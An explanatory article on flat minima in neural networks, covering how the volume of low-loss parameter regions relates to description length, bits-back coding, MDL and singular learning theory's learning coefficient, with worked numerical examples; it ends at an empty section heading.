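# Flatness as a count of nearby parameter settings with similar loss, and its link to description length

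## What is counted when a minimum is called flat?

Flatness is the degree to which a trained neural network's parameters can change without making its performance noticeably worse. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a parameter setting is one choice of values for all of them. A trained network is at a flat minimum if many nearby settings perform almost as well, and at a sharp minimum if nearly every small change makes performance noticeably worse. Researchers have studied flatness since the 1990s because a setting that tolerates error takes fewer digits to write down, and because networks at flat minima have often, though not always, done well on data outside their training set.

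Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, a network that always gives the correct answer probability 1 has a loss of 0 bits, and one that always gives it probability ½ has a loss of 1 bit. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so the loss forms a surface over the space of settings, with one horizontal direction for each weight. This surface is called the loss landscape, and a minimum is a point on it from which no small step leads lower.

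### Counting on a grid

Take a minimum w₀ and choose a tolerance ε, the rise in loss that still counts as "almost as good". The good region is the set of nearby settings that stay within the tolerance, and the local volume is its size:

V(ε) = volume of the settings w near w₀ for which L(w) − L(w₀) ≤ ε.

A computer stores each weight with finite precision, so in practice the settings form a grid. If there are d weights and neighbouring values lie a distance h apart, each grid point accounts for a cube of volume h^d, so the volume V of the good region corresponds to a count of about V/h^d grid points. This approximation works when the region is many grid steps wide in every direction. A region narrower than one step may contain no grid points.

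Suppose a network has two weights, each with 256 allowed values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that 1,024 of its 256 × 256 = 65,536 settings form the good region around some minimum. The spacing h is 1/128, so the good region has an area of 1,024/128² = 0.0625, out of a total area of 4. The count doesn't determine the region's shape. A square patch of 32 by 32 settings contains 1,024, and so does a strip of 4 by 256, in which one weight must be nearly right and the other can take any allowed value. Halving the spacing raises the count to 4,096 good settings out of 262,144, but the number of bits is calculated from the share, which stays at one in 64.

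For some models, the settings can be counted literally. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, reviews results on the binary perceptron, a one-layer network that outputs the sign of a weighted sum and whose weights can only be +1 or −1. A solution is a setting that classifies all the training examples correctly, where the examples are random. Flatness is measured by the local entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of solutions that differ from a chosen setting in a fraction d of the weights, divided by the number of weights N. The local entropy can't exceed the value it would have if every setting at that distance were a solution, which is −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d). Even a close neighbourhood contains a huge number of settings, since with 1,000 weights there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to flip exactly ten.

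The fraction of a solution's neighbours that are also solutions ranges from almost none to almost all. According to the calculations that Malatesta reviews, there are essentially no other solutions around a typical solution until a fixed fraction of all the weights are flipped. Solutions that classify the training examples with a large margin are much rarer. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) reports that, at small distances from such a solution, almost every setting is itself a solution. Extremely sharp and extremely flat solutions therefore exist in the same model, trained on the same data. These results come from methods of statistical physics applied to very large networks with random data, and mathematicians have proved only parts of them.

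### The definition of 1997

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) popularized the term "flat minimum" in *Flat Minima*. They fix a tolerable error and call any parameter setting whose training error does not exceed it an acceptable minimum. A flat minimum is a large connected region of acceptable minima, rather than a single point, and every setting in it gives almost the same function from inputs to outputs.

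Regions of arbitrary shape are hard to work with, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measure a box inside the region. The box is centred at the setting w, with edges parallel to the weight axes. Along each axis it extends a distance Δw in both directions, where Δw is the precision that the corresponding weight needs. With L weights, the volume of the box is 2^L times the product of all the Δw. For the 32-by-32 patch above, each Δw is 0.125 and the volume is 4 × 0.125² = 0.0625, as before. In an earlier conference version, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, they let the box extend as far as the training error stayed tolerable. In 1997 they used a stricter test and let it extend only as far as the network's outputs stayed nearly the same.

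A box can miss most of the region that contains it. If the good region is a ball, the largest cube that fits inside fills 64% of it in two dimensions and 0.4% in ten. Later papers therefore measure the region itself, which requires deciding which settings count as "nearby". *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses the largest connected set around the minimum on which the loss stays within ε of its value at the minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) counts only the settings that can be reached from the chosen one along a straight line without leaving the region. The straight-line rule makes the volume much easier to estimate, but it gives a smaller answer wherever the region bends. Suppose the good settings of a two-weight network form a ring with inner radius 0.9 and outer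 radius 1.1. The whole ring has an area of 1.26, but the part reachable along a straight line from a point halfway between the two edges has an area of only about 0.35.

The tolerance is also a choice. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, count settings with a training loss below 0.1 on most of their tasks and below 0.01 on modular arithmetic, where losses are much lower. They call the threshold arbitrary and report that other thresholds gave broadly the same comparisons. In other cases the threshold could change the result, because one region can be larger than another at a loose tolerance and smaller at a tight one.

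### Region, basin and curvature

Much of the literature calls the good region a "basin", but in an older sense, the basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points from which training ends up there. Most of those starting points have a high loss and so lie outside the good region. The basin of attraction also depends on the training algorithm and its step size, while the good region does not. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two explicitly. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, are less careful. They measure the volume of nearby settings with a loss below 0.1, but they explain why training finds flat minima by the chance of landing in an attraction basin. The measurement supports this explanation only if minima with more low-loss volume around them also have larger attraction basins, and the paper leaves open how to identify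 those basins correctly. A more direct test, which Scherlis and Belrose suggest as future work, would measure the set of initial settings that lead to a given trained behaviour.

Curvature, by contrast, is defined at a single point. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its entries give the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. If the loss around a minimum is exactly quadratic, the Hessian determines the good region. With one weight and second derivative H, the region extends √(2ε/H) to either side. Dinh and colleagues list two common summaries of the Hessian, its largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the steepest direction) and its trace (the sum of the curvatures). They also list ε-sharpness, which fixes a distance from the minimum, instead of a rise in loss, and measures the largest rise within that distance.

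When a loss is not exactly quadratic, curvature and volume can imply completely different degrees of flatness, even with one weight. The table uses a tolerance of 0.01 to compare three losses, each with its only minimum at w = 0.

| Loss | Second derivative at the minimum | Width of the good region | Basin of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.2 | the whole line |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.63 | the whole line |
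| 0.005 × (1 − e^(−10,000w²)) | 100 | infinite | the whole line |

The last loss has by far the highest curvature and also the largest good region, because it rises steeply out of a tiny notch and then levels off at 0.005, which is within the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.001, its good region would shrink to a width of less than 0.01. If training moves downhill in arbitrarily small steps for unlimited time, all three losses have the same basin of attraction, so in this example neither the curvature nor the size of the good region can be inferred from the basin.

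### Similar loss or similar behaviour

Two networks can have the same loss and behave differently. Suppose a picture of a cat has the training label "cat". One parameter setting gives "cat" a probability of 0.80, "dog" 0.19 and "fox" 0.01. Another gives "cat" 0.80, "dog" 0.01 and "fox" 0.19. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so it is 0.32 bits in both cases.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, registers the difference. For a true distribution p and a substitute q it is

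D(p‖q) = sum over outcomes x of p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)).

The best code for messages from a known source gives an outcome of probability p a codeword of about −log₂ p bits, so common outcomes get short codewords. A code built from the wrong distribution uses more bits on average, and the KL divergence is the expected excess length per symbol (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025, *Compressibility Measures Complexity*). If a coin is fair and the code assumes 60% heads, the excess is 0.029 bits per toss. Between the two settings in the cat example, with the first treated as the truth, it is 0.76 bits. The second setting lies inside the first one's loss region at any tolerance, but far outside its KL region at any reasonable tolerance.

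Scherlis and Belrose define both regions and prefer the KL version. They average the divergence from the chosen network over a set of inputs, usually with a cutoff of 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). The KL region requires inputs but no correct answers. It also makes sense around a half-trained network that is not at a minimum of the loss, because a network's divergence from itself is always zero, the lowest possible value. A loss region around such a network would include every nearby setting with lower loss, however differently it behaves. However, the KL region is less closely linked to training, because training lowers the loss and is not designed to preserve the behaviour of any particular network.

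A model's expected loss equals the unavoidable randomness of the data plus the KL divergence of the model from the true distribution. If some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, then "loss within ε of the minimum" and "KL divergence within ε of the truth" describe the same region. Urdshals and colleagues also prove a version for models that are only close to the truth. The volume of the KL region around such a model, with the divergence taken in the opposite direction, matches the volume around the truth up to a constant factor in the tolerance. They assume that the model can represent the true distribution and that every outcome has at least some fixed positive probability. Real networks do not reproduce the true distribution of images or text, so for them it matters which region an author has measured.

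### Many dimensions, and the choice of measure

Small differences in width become huge differences in volume when there are many weights. Widening a region by 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by 1.01^d, where d is the number of weights. That is a gain of about 2% for two weights and a factor of about 10^4321 for a million. Doubling the width in every direction, the case Fan and colleagues use to introduce the idea, multiplies the volume by 2^d, or about 10^301,030 for a million weights.

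Huang and colleagues found gaps of this kind in trained networks. On a set of photographed house numbers, they trained some networks normally and others with an added term in the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. Both kinds fitted the training data perfectly, but they estimated that the good regions of the normal networks were larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. If the networks had about 270,000 weights, the size of a network of the same design that they trained on another image set, an average difference in width of 9% per direction would be enough to produce this gap. A modest error in measured width would also become an enormous error in volume, and such estimates are known to be rough.

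Volume also presupposes a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of settings. The obvious rule is uniform volume, in which equal cubes count equally wherever they lie. This works on a bounded grid but often fails when weights can take any real value, as Scherlis and Belrose found with a small network that reads handwritten digits. Some pixels were blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them had no effect, and the good region stretched to infinity along each of those directions. Dinh and colleagues also prove that for a common type of network, every minimum with non-zero layers has an infinite connected good region at every tolerance, because scaling up one layer and scaling down the next can leave the output unchanged. All such minima are equally flat by uniform volume, so it can't be used to compare them.

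Measuring volume under a prior keeps it finite. A prior is a probability distribution over settings, fixed before seeing the data, and is often the Gaussian distribution from which the initial weights are drawn. Local volume under a prior is the probability that a random draw of the weights from it lands in the good region, so it cannot exceed 1. In the grid example, with every setting equally likely, that probability is 1/64. For example, if two weights have a standard Gaussian prior and the second has no effect, the volume is 8.0% when the first must lie within 0.1 of zero and 0.80% when it must lie within 0.01. These volumes differ by a factor of ten, although both regions have infinite uniform area. Unlike uniform volume, volume under a prior also depends on location. If the first weight must lie within 0.1 of 3, where the prior density is low, the volume falls to 0.09%, though the region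 is as wide as the one within 0.1 of zero.

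## How does the count become a number of bits?

The two-weight network's grid has 65,536 = 2^16 settings, so specifying one exactly takes 16 bits. Specifying one that is good enough takes fewer bits, because 1,024 of the settings are good enough. Suppose those settings form the 32-by-32 patch. The grid can be divided into 64 squares of that size. If the patch is one of these squares, a sender can tell a receiver which one in 6 bits, and the receiver can use any setting inside it. The other 10 bits would only pick out one of 1,024 settings that do about equally well.

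The general formula is

bits to locate = log₂ (total prior mass / prior mass of the good region).

The total mass of a probability distribution is 1, so the number of bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the local volume under the prior. On the grid it is log₂ 64 = 6, and halving the good region would add one bit. With a standard Gaussian prior, it takes 3.65 bits to locate a weight that must lie within 0.1 of zero, and 10.12 bits if the weight must lie within 0.1 of 3. The logarithm also makes huge volume ratios easier to read. Huang and colleagues estimated a gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude, which is about 33,000 bits, or an eighth of a bit per weight in a network of 270,000 weights.

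The formula gives the approximate length of a real message even when the good region has an irregular shape. Suppose the sender and receiver generate the same list of random settings from the prior, and the sender transmits the position of the first good one. If the region's share is one in 64, the best code for that position takes 7.4 bits on average, compared with 6 bits from the formula. If the receiver knows the region's size, the average overhead never exceeds 1.44 bits, however small the region is.

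Hochreiter and Schmidhuber describe a code that needs no shared list. For each weight, the sender starts with the interval of all allowed values and halves it repeatedly, writing one bit per halving to indicate which half contains the weight. The sender stops when every value in the remaining interval is within the precision Δw of the weight. If the allowed values run from −1 to 1 and Δw is 0.125, a weight of 0.3 takes four halvings, ending with the interval from 0.25 to 0.375. Two such weights take 8 bits instead of 6, because the intervals rarely line up with the box.

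Bits to locate also measure how much evidence it takes to find the region. Under the prior alone, the odds that a random setting of the two-weight network is good are 1 to 63. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so six bits make them about even. Finding a good setting by random guessing would take 2^6 = 64 guesses on average. For a real network, the number is far larger. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M, a small language model, is about one in 10^360,000,000, or 1.2 billion bits.

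### How the amount of data sets the tolerance

All these numbers depend on the tolerance, which has been arbitrary so far. A two-part code gives a reason to choose a particular tolerance. Wallace and Georgeff (1983), in *A General Objective for Inductive Inference*, define an explanation of some data as two binary strings, one specifying a theory and the other how well it fits. For a neural network, the sender first transmits a setting of the weights and then the correct outputs, in a code built from the network's predictions. If the loss is measured in bits, the length of the second part is n times the average loss, where n is the number of training examples. The best model is the one with the shortest total message.

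A looser tolerance ε makes the setting cheaper to send, but it can lengthen the second part by as much as nε bits. If the loss is quadratic in d weights, the width of the good region grows as √ε in every direction, so its volume grows as ε^(d/2). Apart from a constant, the cost to minimise is therefore

(d/2) log₂(1/ε) + nε.

Setting the derivative to zero gives ε = 0.72 d/n bits, so for a given model the best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. At this tolerance, the imprecision adds at most 0.72 bits per weight over the whole data set, whatever its size. Sending the weights takes another half a bit per weight each time n doubles.

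A finer tolerance would be wasted, because the data don't determine the weights that precisely. Urdshals and colleagues point out that even the best-fitting setting typically has a KL divergence of order 1/n from the true distribution, because the sample is finite. They also extend the calculation to losses that are not quadratic at the minimum, where the learning coefficient replaces d/2.

A coin is the simplest case because it has one parameter, the probability of heads. Suppose 10,000 tosses give 5,000 heads. A code built for 60% heads would use 294 more bits than one built for 50%. A code built for 51% would use 2.9 extra bits and one built for 50.5% only 0.7, so stating the bias in steps much finer than 0.01 saves little. Steps of 0.01 give 100 possible values, and specifying one of them takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits. This is half of log₂ 10,000 because the uncertainty in an estimated bias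 shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses.

The table gives the cost for several step sizes, averaged over the possible rounding errors.

| Step between allowed biases | Bits to state the bias | Extra bits for the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 24.0 | 27.4 |
| 0.02 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.0173 | 5.9 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

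The description length has a broad minimum, so a step double or half the best size adds little to it. A step ten times too small adds more than two bits for every weight in the network.

We can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to include the bias as a parameter. If 5,100 of the tosses had come up heads, a code built for 51% would save 2.9 bits compared with assuming a fair coin, which is less than the 6.6 bits needed to state the bias. With 5,200 heads, a code built for 52% would save 11.5 bits, so including the parameter would shorten the total description.

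*An information measure for classification* (Wallace and Boulton, 1968) derives the best step for a computer program that sorts objects into classes. The program's message includes the average measurements of each class, which have to be rounded. Take n objects whose measurements have standard deviation σ. Stating their average in steps of b takes −ln b nats plus a constant (a nat is 1.44 bits), so a larger step shortens this part of the message. However, the squared rounding error is b²/12 on average, which adds nb²/(24σ²) nats to the description of the objects. The sum of the two lengths is smallest at b = σ√(12/n). If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, σ is 0.5 for equally common heads and tails, and the best step for 10,000 tosses is 0.0173, which gives a total of 6.6 bits. The paper's separate formula for the relative sizes of classes gives the same total for two equally common classes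 and 10,000 objects.

### The bits-back argument

A two-part code still has to transmit one particular setting. If the good region is a ring or a slanting strip, it matches no square of the chessboard, and the sender may have to use the full 16 bits to specify an exact setting. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), explain how the sender can recover the extra bits. In their setup, the sender knows the inputs and correct outputs of the training examples. The receiver knows the inputs, the network's architecture, the prior and the learning algorithm, but not the correct outputs.

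The sender runs the learning algorithm, which produces a probability distribution over settings, called the posterior. In the grid example, suppose the posterior is uniform over the 1,024 good settings. The sender needs 10 random bits to pick one, and can take them from another message that the receiver also wants, provided that message's bits look random. The sender then transmits the chosen setting exactly, using 16 bits, followed by the correct outputs, in a code based on that setting's predictions.

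The receiver decodes the setting and then the outputs, which completes the training set. Running the same learning algorithm on that set produces the same posterior, and hence the same 1,024 good settings. From the setting the sender picked, the receiver can work out the 10 bits of the other message that determined the choice. Those 10 bits didn't have to be sent separately, so sending the network takes a net 16 − 10 = 6 bits, whatever the region's shape.

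For weights that can take any real value, the sender writes the chosen value w to within a very fine step t. With prior density P and posterior density Q, sending w takes −log₂ t − log₂ P(w) bits, and the receiver recovers the −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) random bits used to choose w. The step t cancels when the second quantity is subtracted from the first, so writing w with more digits doesn't increase the net length. That length is log₂ (Q(w)/P(w)) bits, and its average over values drawn from Q is D(Q‖P), the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior.

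Suppose the prior for a weight is a standard Gaussian and the posterior is a Gaussian centred on zero. If the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.01, the weight takes 5.9 bits to send. At 0.1 it takes 2.6 bits, and at 1 it takes none, because the posterior is then the same as the prior and the data have not constrained the weight. Hinton and van Camp describe this as adding noise to the weights. Noisier weights take fewer bits to send, but they make the network's predictions less accurate, so the correct outputs take more bits to send.

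The net cost equals the number of bits needed to locate the good region when the posterior is the prior restricted to that region. Any other distribution inside the region gives a higher net cost, though often only slightly. Scherlis and Belrose use a uniform distribution over the region, which makes no difference if the prior is also uniform. With a standard Gaussian prior and a weight that must lie within 0.1 of 3, the uniform distribution raises the net cost from 10.12 to 10.14 bits.

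Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit the coding scheme to a 1990 paper by Wallace and only its name to Hinton and van Camp. They also show that the sender's best distribution is the exact Bayesian posterior. The total message length is then −log₂ of the average probability that the model assigns to the data across all settings, weighted by the prior. Any other distribution adds its KL divergence from the exact posterior to that length. With a uniform prior on the coin's bias, bits-back coding describes the 10,000 tosses in 10,006.32 bits on average, while the best rounded bias needs about 10,006.57. The saving of a quarter of a bit would recur for every well-determined parameter.

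### Why a file on disk can cost more

When someone saves a single rounded network to disk, there is usually no second message and nobody reruns the training, so no bits are recovered. The file's length then counts every digit stored, including those that don't affect the network's performance.

Rounding all weights to the same step is especially wasteful. If one weight needs 1,024 distinguishable values and another needs only four, 10 + 2 = 12 bits are enough, but a common step uses 20. Hinton and van Camp call this "a terrible waste of bits". Separate steps would help, but the file would then have to record them.

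Even separate rounding steps work badly if the weights can compensate for each other. Suppose two weights can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but their sum must be within 0.01 of zero. The good region is a thin diagonal strip that covers about 1% of the square, so it takes 6.6 bits to locate. Rounding the weights independently is safe only if each stays within 0.005 of its intended value, and the small box this allows takes 15.3 bits to locate. Encoding the sum and the difference instead would save nearly all of the extra bits, but combinations that work so well can be hard to find in a large network. A shared list of random settings would work for a region of any shape, but the sender would have to search through about 2^b settings to find one in a region that takes b bits to locate. The number of bits needed to locate a region therefore indicates what an ideal code could achieve, and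 practical compression may fall well short.

### A short description that predicted nothing

Hinton and van Camp trained a network to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements while minimising the total message length. The network had 521 weights but only 105 training examples. Its squared error on 420 test molecules, divided by the error from always guessing the average, was 0.286, compared with 0.967 for the same network without a penalty on its weights and 0.317 for weight decay, a standard method that penalises large weights. This is a modest advantage over weight decay on one task, and they called the results preliminary.

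Hinton and van Camp obtained this result only by phasing in the penalty on the weights' description length, starting at 5% of its full value. When they applied the full penalty from the beginning, training quickly made all the weights equal, and the network used only its output bias to predict the average every time. This useless network had the shortest total description. They called this a "serious embarrassment" for either the minimum description length principle or their way of describing the weights.

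The fault may well lie in their coding scheme. They adjusted the prior to fit the weights during training but did not count the bits needed to send the prior, which makes the message for a network with identical weights look shorter than it is. It is also possible that, with only 105 examples, the better predictions saved fewer bits than the more informative weights added. The shortest message under a particular coding scheme need not come from the network that predicts best.

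### From classification to flat minima

Ray Solomonoff proposed in the early 1960s to base inductive inference on short encodings of data. Honkela and Valpola say his version had limited practical use because it relied on universal Turing machines. They credit Wallace and Boulton with the first learning algorithm that applied the idea to ordinary statistical models. Wallace and Boulton treated the limited precision of parameters as essential. They conceded that people might object to their choice of prior, but argued that the important parts of their formula came from the size of the interval around each parameter value, not from the prior's shape.

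Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978, originally with two-part codes. Later, Rissanen, in *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling* (1986), defined the complexity of a data set relative to a class of models as the fewest binary digits that can encode the data with the help of that class. Sun and Nielsen (2023), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, give the classical approximation for a well-behaved model with D parameters and N observations. To the cost of the data under the best-fitting setting it adds

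(D/2) log(N/2π) + log ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ,

where I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's predictions change with its parameters. The two terms together are roughly the logarithm of the number of distributions that N observations are enough to tell apart. For 10,000 tosses of a coin there are about 125 distinguishable biases, which gives 7.0 bits. The uniform prior gave 6.3 because it puts more weight on biases near one half than the prior behind this formula does.

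David MacKay's 1992 work on Bayesian neural networks reached the same quantity by a different route. A Bayesian compares models by their evidence, the probability that each assigns to the data when averaged over its prior. If only a narrow range of settings fits the data, the evidence is approximately the probability of the data under the best setting, multiplied by the fraction of the prior's range that remains plausible after seeing the data. MacKay called this fraction the Occam factor. In the coin example, the plausible range has an effective width of 0.0125 out of 1, so the factor is about 1/80. Its negative base-2 logarithm is 6.3 bits, the same as the extra length in bits-back coding. To reach the same evidence as a model that assumes a fair coin, the model with an adjustable bias must make the data about 80 times more probable at its best setting than the fair-coin model does.

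MacKay estimated the plausible range around an already trained network and allowed for correlations between weights. Hinton and van Camp adjusted the ranges during training but treated the weights as independent. They cited MacKay's finding that the correlations are significant in networks trained the standard way, but expected their own training method to suppress them.

In their 1994 conference paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber then argued that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to specify than a sharp one, because the weights at a sharp minimum need high precision and many of those at a flat one don't. Their algorithm minimises the training error plus a multiple of the sum of −log Δw over all the weights. Up to a constant, that sum is the number of bits needed to locate the box. The ranges Δw play a similar role to the standard deviations in Hinton and van Camp's method. In their 1997 paper,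 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber note that the bits-back argument with a uniform prior gives much the same total. They set the tolerable error separately for each task, at 0.0001 in one experiment and 0.13 in another, rather than deriving it from the number of examples.

### Parameter count, file size and shortest program

Adding a third weight that has no effect on the output would increase the two-weight network's file from 16 to 24 bits, at 8 bits per weight. The number of bits needed to locate the good region would stay at 6, because the region and the space of settings would grow by the same factor. Something similar happened when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained a network with 20 hidden units to decide which side of a line a point lies on. Their algorithm left only one unit affecting the output, although the other 19 were still part of the network.

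The number of bits needed to locate the parameters can also exceed the size of the file that stores them. If a weight must lie within 0.1 of 10 and the prior is a standard Gaussian, locating it takes about 76 bits, but a common 16-bit number format can store the value 10 exactly. The difference arises because the prior assigns extremely low probability to weights near 10, while the format uses 16 bits for every value it can represent.

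The length of the shortest program that prints the weights is yet another quantity. *A Tutorial Introduction*, Peter Grünwald's guide to minimum description length, contrasts a regular sequence of binary digits, which a very short program can print, with a sequence from a fair coin, for which the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the sequence. If a network worked only when its weights followed the digits of π to high precision, a short program could print them, but the region of working weights would be tiny under a Gaussian prior, so locating it would take many bits.

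## Why are parameter count and curvature not enough?

In the two-part code of the previous section, the number of bits needed to describe the weights grows as (d/2) log₂ n, where d is the number of weights and n the number of training examples. For a million weights and a million examples, that is about ten million bits. The formula assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the minimum. Neural networks break this assumption, and describing their weights can then take far fewer bits.

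### The classical result

Suppose the loss around a minimum is exactly quadratic, with curvatures H₁, …, H_d along its d principal directions. The good region is then an ellipsoid that extends √(2ε/Hᵢ) to either side along direction i. Its volume is the product of these half-widths times k_d, the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1:

V(ε) = k_d (2ε)^(d/2) / √(H₁H₂⋯H_d).

The number of bits needed to locate the region is therefore

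(d/2) log₂(1/ε) + ½ log₂(H₁H₂⋯H_d) + a constant.

Since the best tolerance is proportional to 1/n, the first term grows as (d/2) log₂ n. The curvature affects only the second term, which stays fixed as the data set grows. Multiplying every curvature by 100 adds 3.3 bits per weight, the same amount the first term gains when the data set becomes 100 times larger.

In the classical formula, the parameter count gives the leading term. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) points out that this count is the same for every minimum of a given model. Comparing two minima therefore requires the curvature term. However, if even one curvature is zero, the product H₁H₂⋯H_d is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

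### How neural networks break the assumption

A statistical model is regular if different parameter settings always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. The second condition means that moving the weights in any direction changes the distribution at a nonzero rate. A model that fails either condition is singular.

Parameter count and curvature are both inadequate even for a network with two weights. Suppose the network multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, so its output is w₁w₂x. The settings (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) both halve the input. Moving along the curve w₁w₂ = 0.5 doesn't change the output, so the loss has no curvature in that direction.

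This kind of degeneracy is easy to handle, because we can leave out the flat direction and count only the one that curves. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gives the example of a loss that depends on ten variables only through a sum of eight squares. Such a model is as complex as a regular model with eight weights. Lau and colleagues agree that the Hessian formula works for very benign degeneracies, but not in general.

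The formula fails if the correct output of the two-weight network is always zero. For inputs with an average square of 1, the mean squared error is w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0. These zero-loss settings form two lines that cross at the origin. At the crossing, either weight can change freely while the other stays at zero, but the loss rises if both change. The Hessian there is the zero matrix, so both weights could appear free from the curvature alone. Low-rank adaptation, a common method of fine-tuning language models, adds a product of two small matrices to existing weights, so it can produce crossings of the same kind.

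The form of the degeneracy also varies across the landscape. Some degeneracies, such as the freedom to scale up one layer and scale down the next, are present at almost every parameter setting. Murfet considers these generic symmetries fairly uninteresting. He is more interested in how solutions to the same problem can differ in their degree of degeneracy, which a Bayesian learner would trade off against accuracy.

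### The volume law

Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with such models. His theory uses a general law for the volume of the good region:

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The exponent λ is a positive rational number called the learning coefficient, and m is a positive integer called its multiplicity. The law holds for any analytic loss, meaning one that equals a convergent power series in the weights near every setting. Lau and colleagues apply the law to a small ball around one minimum and call the exponent the local learning coefficient (LLC).

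If m is 1, halving a small tolerance increases the number of bits needed to locate the region by λ. In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2 and m is 1, so the classical result is a special case. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller than d/2, and it can differ between minima of the same network.

When the loss is a product of even powers of the weights and the measure is uniform, a weight raised to the power 2k contributes 1/(2k). The learning coefficient λ is the smallest contribution, and the multiplicity m is the number of weights that share it. In w₁²w₂², both weights contribute 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. In w₁²w₂⁴, the contributions are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

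The rule comes from Watanabe's zeta function, the average of the loss raised to the power z. If a weight is uniform between −1 and 1, the average of (w²)^z is 1/(2z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −1/2. Averages of independent factors multiply, so the zeta function of w₁²w₂² is 1/(2z + 1)², and that of w₁²w₂⁴ is 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)). The largest z at which the function becomes infinite is −λ, and the number of factors that become infinite there is m.

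Most losses are not products of powers, but Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a suitable change of coordinates can turn any analytic function into such a product near each of its zeros, up to a smooth factor. Because the change stretches volume unevenly, a new coordinate that appears to the power h in the stretching factor contributes (h + 1)/(2k) instead of 1/(2k). *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) uses an equivalent rule to define λ.

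Polar coordinates illustrate the correction. The loss w₁² + w₂² is r², where r is the distance from the origin, and a small patch has area r dr dθ. The exponent of r is 2k = 2 in the loss and h = 1 in the area, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. With d weights, the volume factor is r^(d−1), which gives the classical value λ = d/2.

### Four losses on a square

The table applies the law to four losses on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. The share is the fraction of the square in which the loss is at most 0.0001. The last column shows how the description length changes at a much tighter tolerance.

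| Loss | λ | m | Share at ε = 0.0001 | Bits at ε = 0.0001 | Bits at ε = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.0079% | 13.6 | 26.9 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 19% | 2.4 | 5.7 |

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the good region is a disc of radius 0.01. For the loss w₁², it is a strip where w₁ is within 0.01 of zero and w₂ can take any value. The second model effectively has one fewer parameter, and its description length is about half that of the first.

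For w₁²w₂², the product of the two weights must lie within 0.01 of zero. If w₂ itself is within 0.01 of zero, any w₁ is allowed, and these settings make up 1% of the square. Otherwise w₁ must lie within 0.01/|w₂| of zero. When |w₂| is between 0.5 and 1, the permitted range of w₁ is on average half as wide as when |w₂| is between 0.25 and 0.5, but the band of w₂ values is twice as wide. The two bands therefore contribute equal areas, and so does each further halving of |w₂| down to about 0.01. The number of halvings is proportional to log(1/ε), which produces the logarithm in the volume law. Altogether, the permitted settings fill 0.01 × (1 + ln 100) = 5.6% of the square.

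The loss is w₁²w₂⁴ if the small network applies its second weight twice, so that its output is w₁w₂²x, and the correct output is again zero. When w₂ is within 0.1 of zero, the loss is low enough for every w₁ in the square, and this strip fills 10% of the square. Settings with low enough loss and w₂ farther from zero fill another 9%.

The last two models use both weights but take fewer bits to describe than the model that uses only one. Reducing the number of parameters is therefore only one way to shorten the description. A loss can also be flat because only certain combinations of parameter changes affect it, and error correction can produce a small λ in this way.

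The learning coefficient of a region depends on its most degenerate points. Away from the origin, w₁²w₂⁴ behaves like a multiple of w₁² near the line w₁ = 0, where the local λ is 1/2, and like a multiple of w₂⁴ near the line w₂ = 0, where the local λ is 1/4. The second line contributes far more volume at small tolerances, so the whole region also has λ = 1/4. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues that singular models have to be analysed point by point, because the loss can behave differently around equally perfect settings.

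### A description length for singular models

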